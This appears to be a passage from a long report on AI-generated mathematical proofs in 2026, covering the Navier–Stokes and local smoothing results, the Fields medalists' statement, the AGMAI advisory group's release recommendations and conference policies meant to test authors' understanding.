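q(1 − q)²⁴(1 − q²)²⁴(1 − q³)²⁴…

and write τ(n) for the coefficient of qⁿ. Ramanujan conjectured that for every prime p, the size of τ(p) is at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the limit is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne proved the conjecture in 1974 with theories that other mathematicians had spent decades developing, and that seem to have little to do with multiplying out a product.

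Sarnak expects the prover to fail. He thinks most theorems of this kind depend on theories, which also let people understand and communicate the proofs. If he is wrong, mathematicians could learn that important statements are true without any idea why, and he says they would then have to "rethink what mathematics is".

OpenAI's agents could consult existing research, so they did not take Sarnak's test or anything close to it. Gamburd compares the run to Stockfish, a chess program that extends what people already know about the game, rather than to AlphaZero. The proof therefore can't show whether a machine could do without human theory. The agents' use of existing ideas did help readers, because Lei and Ren could explain the pulses in terms that specialists already knew. Readers of a proof that passed Sarnak's test might have no such starting point.

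### Unread or unreadable

Gamburd distinguishes a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read in a lifetime. When he finished his essay on 20 September, he knew of no one who had read all 166 pages of the proof, but he accepted that people presumably could. He expects unreadable proofs soon, because AI provers are rewarded in training for correct proofs whether or not anyone can follow them.

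A proof can be unreadable because of its size, like the 200-terabyte one, but a short proof can be unreadable too. Venkatesh's example is William McCune's 1993 computer proof. A group, one of the basic structures of algebra, is normally defined by several axioms, and McCune's program showed that a single equation is enough. The proof has thirty lines, but Venkatesh says a person cannot follow any two consecutive ones.

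The evidence suggests that OpenAI's manuscript is understandable but largely unread. Constantin and colleagues extracted the main properties of the flow within nine days of its release, and Lei and Ren later explained the whole mechanism. Few others have yet worked through the estimates in detail, but these readers could explain what the parts of the construction do and why it needs them. Nobody has found a comparable explanation for the number 7,825.

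Probably nobody will ever read all 616,000 lines of Lean, but anyone who wants to understand the blow-up can study the written proof instead.

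## How OpenAI and mathematical institutions responded

Specialists need weeks or months to work through a manuscript like OpenAI's, and nobody had agreed to do this when the company released it on 8 September. A human author would normally have given talks about the proof and answered questions. Over the next three months, mathematicians tried to make AI companies responsible for some of this work.

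### The Fields Medalists' statement

On 11 September, 25 Fields medalists, including Hairer, Maynard, Scholze and Deligne, published a joint statement. Tao (2026) explained in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that the statement came out of a week of discussions among the signatories, who thought the matter too urgent for wider consultation.

The signatories argue that AI companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while mathematicians want the new ideas that come from solving them. A solution used to be a reliable sign that someone had found such ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. If AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solution no longer shows that anyone has learned anything. The signatories fear that mass-producing answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

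The signatories also object to rushed announcements, which leave no time to write a proof up properly, isolate its new methods and cite earlier work. Readers of the Navier–Stokes manuscript made similar complaints, though the statement doesn't mention that problem or OpenAI. The signatories want mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they make no specific demands, such as what a company should do differently with its next proof.

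The statement had more than 7,000 signatures within a week. Gowers did not sign it, but *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) begins with a story that supports one of the statement's points, that people learn from working on problems. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he noticed a pattern in the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that for nth powers, the differences always reach the constant n! after n steps.

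Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, objected more directly in one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that mathematicians have changed their idea of a valid proof several times, and that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it sometimes does with human work. This is a fair description of what has happened with the Navier–Stokes proof so far, but it leaves open why mathematicians would take on that work.

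Mathematicians had raised the issue of understanding before September. In June, Michael Harris of Columbia University wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding, and that the industry's publicity distorts this goal. Harris also co-wrote the Leiden Declaration on AI and Mathematics. According to The Next Web, he and his co-authors called for more public oversight of the industry and for public computing infrastructure as an alternative to companies' systems.

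OpenAI had acknowledged these concerns the month before it released the Navier–Stokes proof. When it released ten results in August, it expressed "deep respect and understanding" for the Leiden signatories and others worried about AI's impact, according to Science Media Centre's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*.

### The advisory group

After the Fields Medalists' statement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead formed an independent group, with OpenAI's agreement, and invited others to join. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), or AGMAI, announced its creation on 21 September. Its nine members include Gowers, Hairer, the physicist Edward Witten and De Lellis, who helped develop convex integration, one of the older methods most similar to OpenAI's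 pulses.

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts AGMAI, whose members are unpaid. The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly, but it has no power over what a company does.

In *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published the same day, OpenAI reported that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other open problems. The group's first task was to advise the company on how to release these results. The task did not include deciding how fast OpenAI should solve more problems or finding people to explain the Navier–Stokes proof, which was already public.

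In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) acknowledged that companies can ignore the group's advice or use it for publicity, and that nine people can't represent the whole range of opinion among mathematicians. But Hairer had signed the September statement, which called on companies to act, and thought it would be hypocritical to refuse when one of them asked how. The mathematician Jérôme Buzzi replied that companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet scholarly standards if they had been interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to organize themselves.

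### What the group asked for

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) followed on 29 September, after the group received more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It begins with a request that companies stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outsiders can't use, and the rest is advice for companies that continue to do so.

By long-standing custom, mathematicians who publish a paper understand its argument, have checked it and take responsibility for it. If one mathematician fully understands an AI-generated proof, AGMAI wants that person to follow the custom by posting the paper, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. If nobody understands the proof, AGMAI wants the company to prepare it as well as its models can, then help pay for people to understand it.

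The group's conditions for the funding were that existing nonprofit institutions should decide how to spend it, and that the work of understanding the proof should be "organic and community led", not directed by OpenAI.

OpenAI's release of 6 October was the first test of this advice. The company announced that it had drawn on the group's recommendations; *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the post. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later, and its figures allow a comparison with the advice.

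| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Put the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Posted them in its own GitHub repository |
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Did this for 10 of 372 problems |
| Formalize the proofs as far as possible | Supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| Report the time and cost of each result | Gave an average of about three hours of computing |
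| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 problems tried |

The last item matters because a list of successes alone doesn't show how capable a model is. The 372 results came from 4,000 problems, a rate of about 9%. Even that is generous, since OpenAI counted only 63% of the 372 as fully solved. The company had earlier announced a rate of 45%, presumably for a different set of problems.

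AGMAI also asked for friendly introductions, standard terminology and citations to earlier work. In *Community and Company*, the researcher Sophie Huiberts criticized the released manuscripts for errors, inconsistent formatting and missing attribution. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

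The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) rejected the whole release. Mathematicians had launched the association in the week of the Navier–Stokes announcement, although Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that they had begun planning it earlier. In a statement on 7 October, AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request, to stop testing problems on internal models, and urged mathematicians to end their work with the company. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," its members wrote. Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy making the same complaint to Ramanujan about his strange new identities, but agreed that mathematicians should press AI companies to behave better.

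AHM was right that OpenAI had not followed AGMAI's first request. OpenAI could reply that it already had many of these results when AGMAI made the request, but it could not say this about its next release.

### The local smoothing proof

OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture on 18 October, 19 days after AGMAI had asked companies to stop. The conjecture dates from 1991 and concerns how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which says that a set containing a needle pointing in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even if the set has zero volume. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in 2026 for work that included a proof of the three-dimensional case.

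The company put the proof into Lean the next day and published both versions on 26 October, together with announcements in computer science and physics. In OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, it described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data", which people would still have to turn into understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to do this. On their advice, it handled the three results differently, as IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Verge, describes:

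- **Local smoothing:** OpenAI published the AI-generated proof and left mathematicians to organize their own efforts to interpret it.
- **The exponential time hypothesis:** This is a widely held assumption that some problems can't be solved much faster than by brute force. OpenAI announced that it was false and planned to set up outside research groups to explain why.
- **Quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force:** OpenAI withheld the result until a group of outside experts could decide how to release it.

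Like the Navier–Stokes proof, the local smoothing proof came with a text that mathematicians could try to read, but without an explanation by someone who had understood it. The main differences were that OpenAI waited eight days instead of three, consulted specialists first and no longer presented the manuscript as finished scholarship. Brendan Hassett, a mathematician at Brown University, thought the result looked well founded but had not yet checked the Lean proof.

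AGMAI's principle is that mathematicians should lead the work. Leaving them to organize themselves fits that principle, but having OpenAI choose the shepherds fits it less well. Several researchers complained to The Verge that the company was adding a barrier by picking the experts who would manage the process. They wanted the whole field to be able to start on the difficult work of checking the results.

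Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) criticized the company on 5 November for a lack of transparency that was still causing problems two months after its first advances. The physics result is the clearest example, since outsiders could not assess a proof they hadn't seen. The criticism is weaker for local smoothing, because anyone could read the manuscript and run the Lean check, and mathematicians mainly lacked an explanation.

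### Making authors show that they understand

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted an experimental policy for 2027 to try to deal with the same problem. Its program committee argued in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and the submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

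In November the conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 at the two previous editions. The limit of five evidently did not keep the total down, though it may have stopped a few people from submitting dozens.

A video is some evidence of understanding, because viewers can tell whether the speaker knows which steps matter, but the speaker could be reading a script that an AI system wrote. Answers to live questions are harder to script, and a group of theory faculty wants hiring committees to ask such questions. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Fortnow describes the group's nonbinding proposal that committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and test how well the candidate understands them. Candidates would then gain little from a long list of AI-written papers and more from knowing three of them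 thoroughly.

Rules like these work because authors want publication or a job. OpenAI needs neither, so no conference or hiring committee can make it explain the Navier–Stokes proof. The outside mathematicians who could explain it have trouble justifying the time, a problem Huiberts describes from experience. In a paper on smoothed analysis, a way of studying how fast algorithms run on slightly perturbed inputs, Huiberts and a co-author improved the known bounds, mostly with existing ideas. Other researchers valued the paper because it was much easier to read than earlier work. But Huiberts writes that without the new bounds, it would have been hard to justify the time spent on the writing.

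If AI companies publish the new results first, they take away the usual reward for a good explanation. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000 to produce. A specialist who spends a month explaining one costs far more, which is why AGMAI's request for funding is probably its most important.

### Where the explanations have come from

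None of these measures produced the existing explanations of the Navier–Stokes proof. Constantin and colleagues had extracted the main properties of the flow before AGMAI existed, and Lei and Ren posted the first half of their account on the day AGMAI published its recommendations. No institution appears to have announced a workshop, seminar series or fund devoted to the proof, although it solved a Millennium Prize Problem.

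STOC's rule should already have produced hundreds of short explanations, but only of papers submitted to the conference. When OpenAI announced the groups for its computer science result, they were still only a promise, as was any funding of the kind AGMAI had in mind.

The Aaronson–Ambainis proof was explained quickly because of a simpler arrangement. Physical Superintelligence chose the specialists itself, much as OpenAI chose its shepherds, but gave them the proof before announcing it. Few proofs will have such well-prepared readers, but for those that do, a company could arrange this privately by waiting a few weeks before the announcement. OpenAI did not wait that long with either Navier–Stokes or local smoothing.
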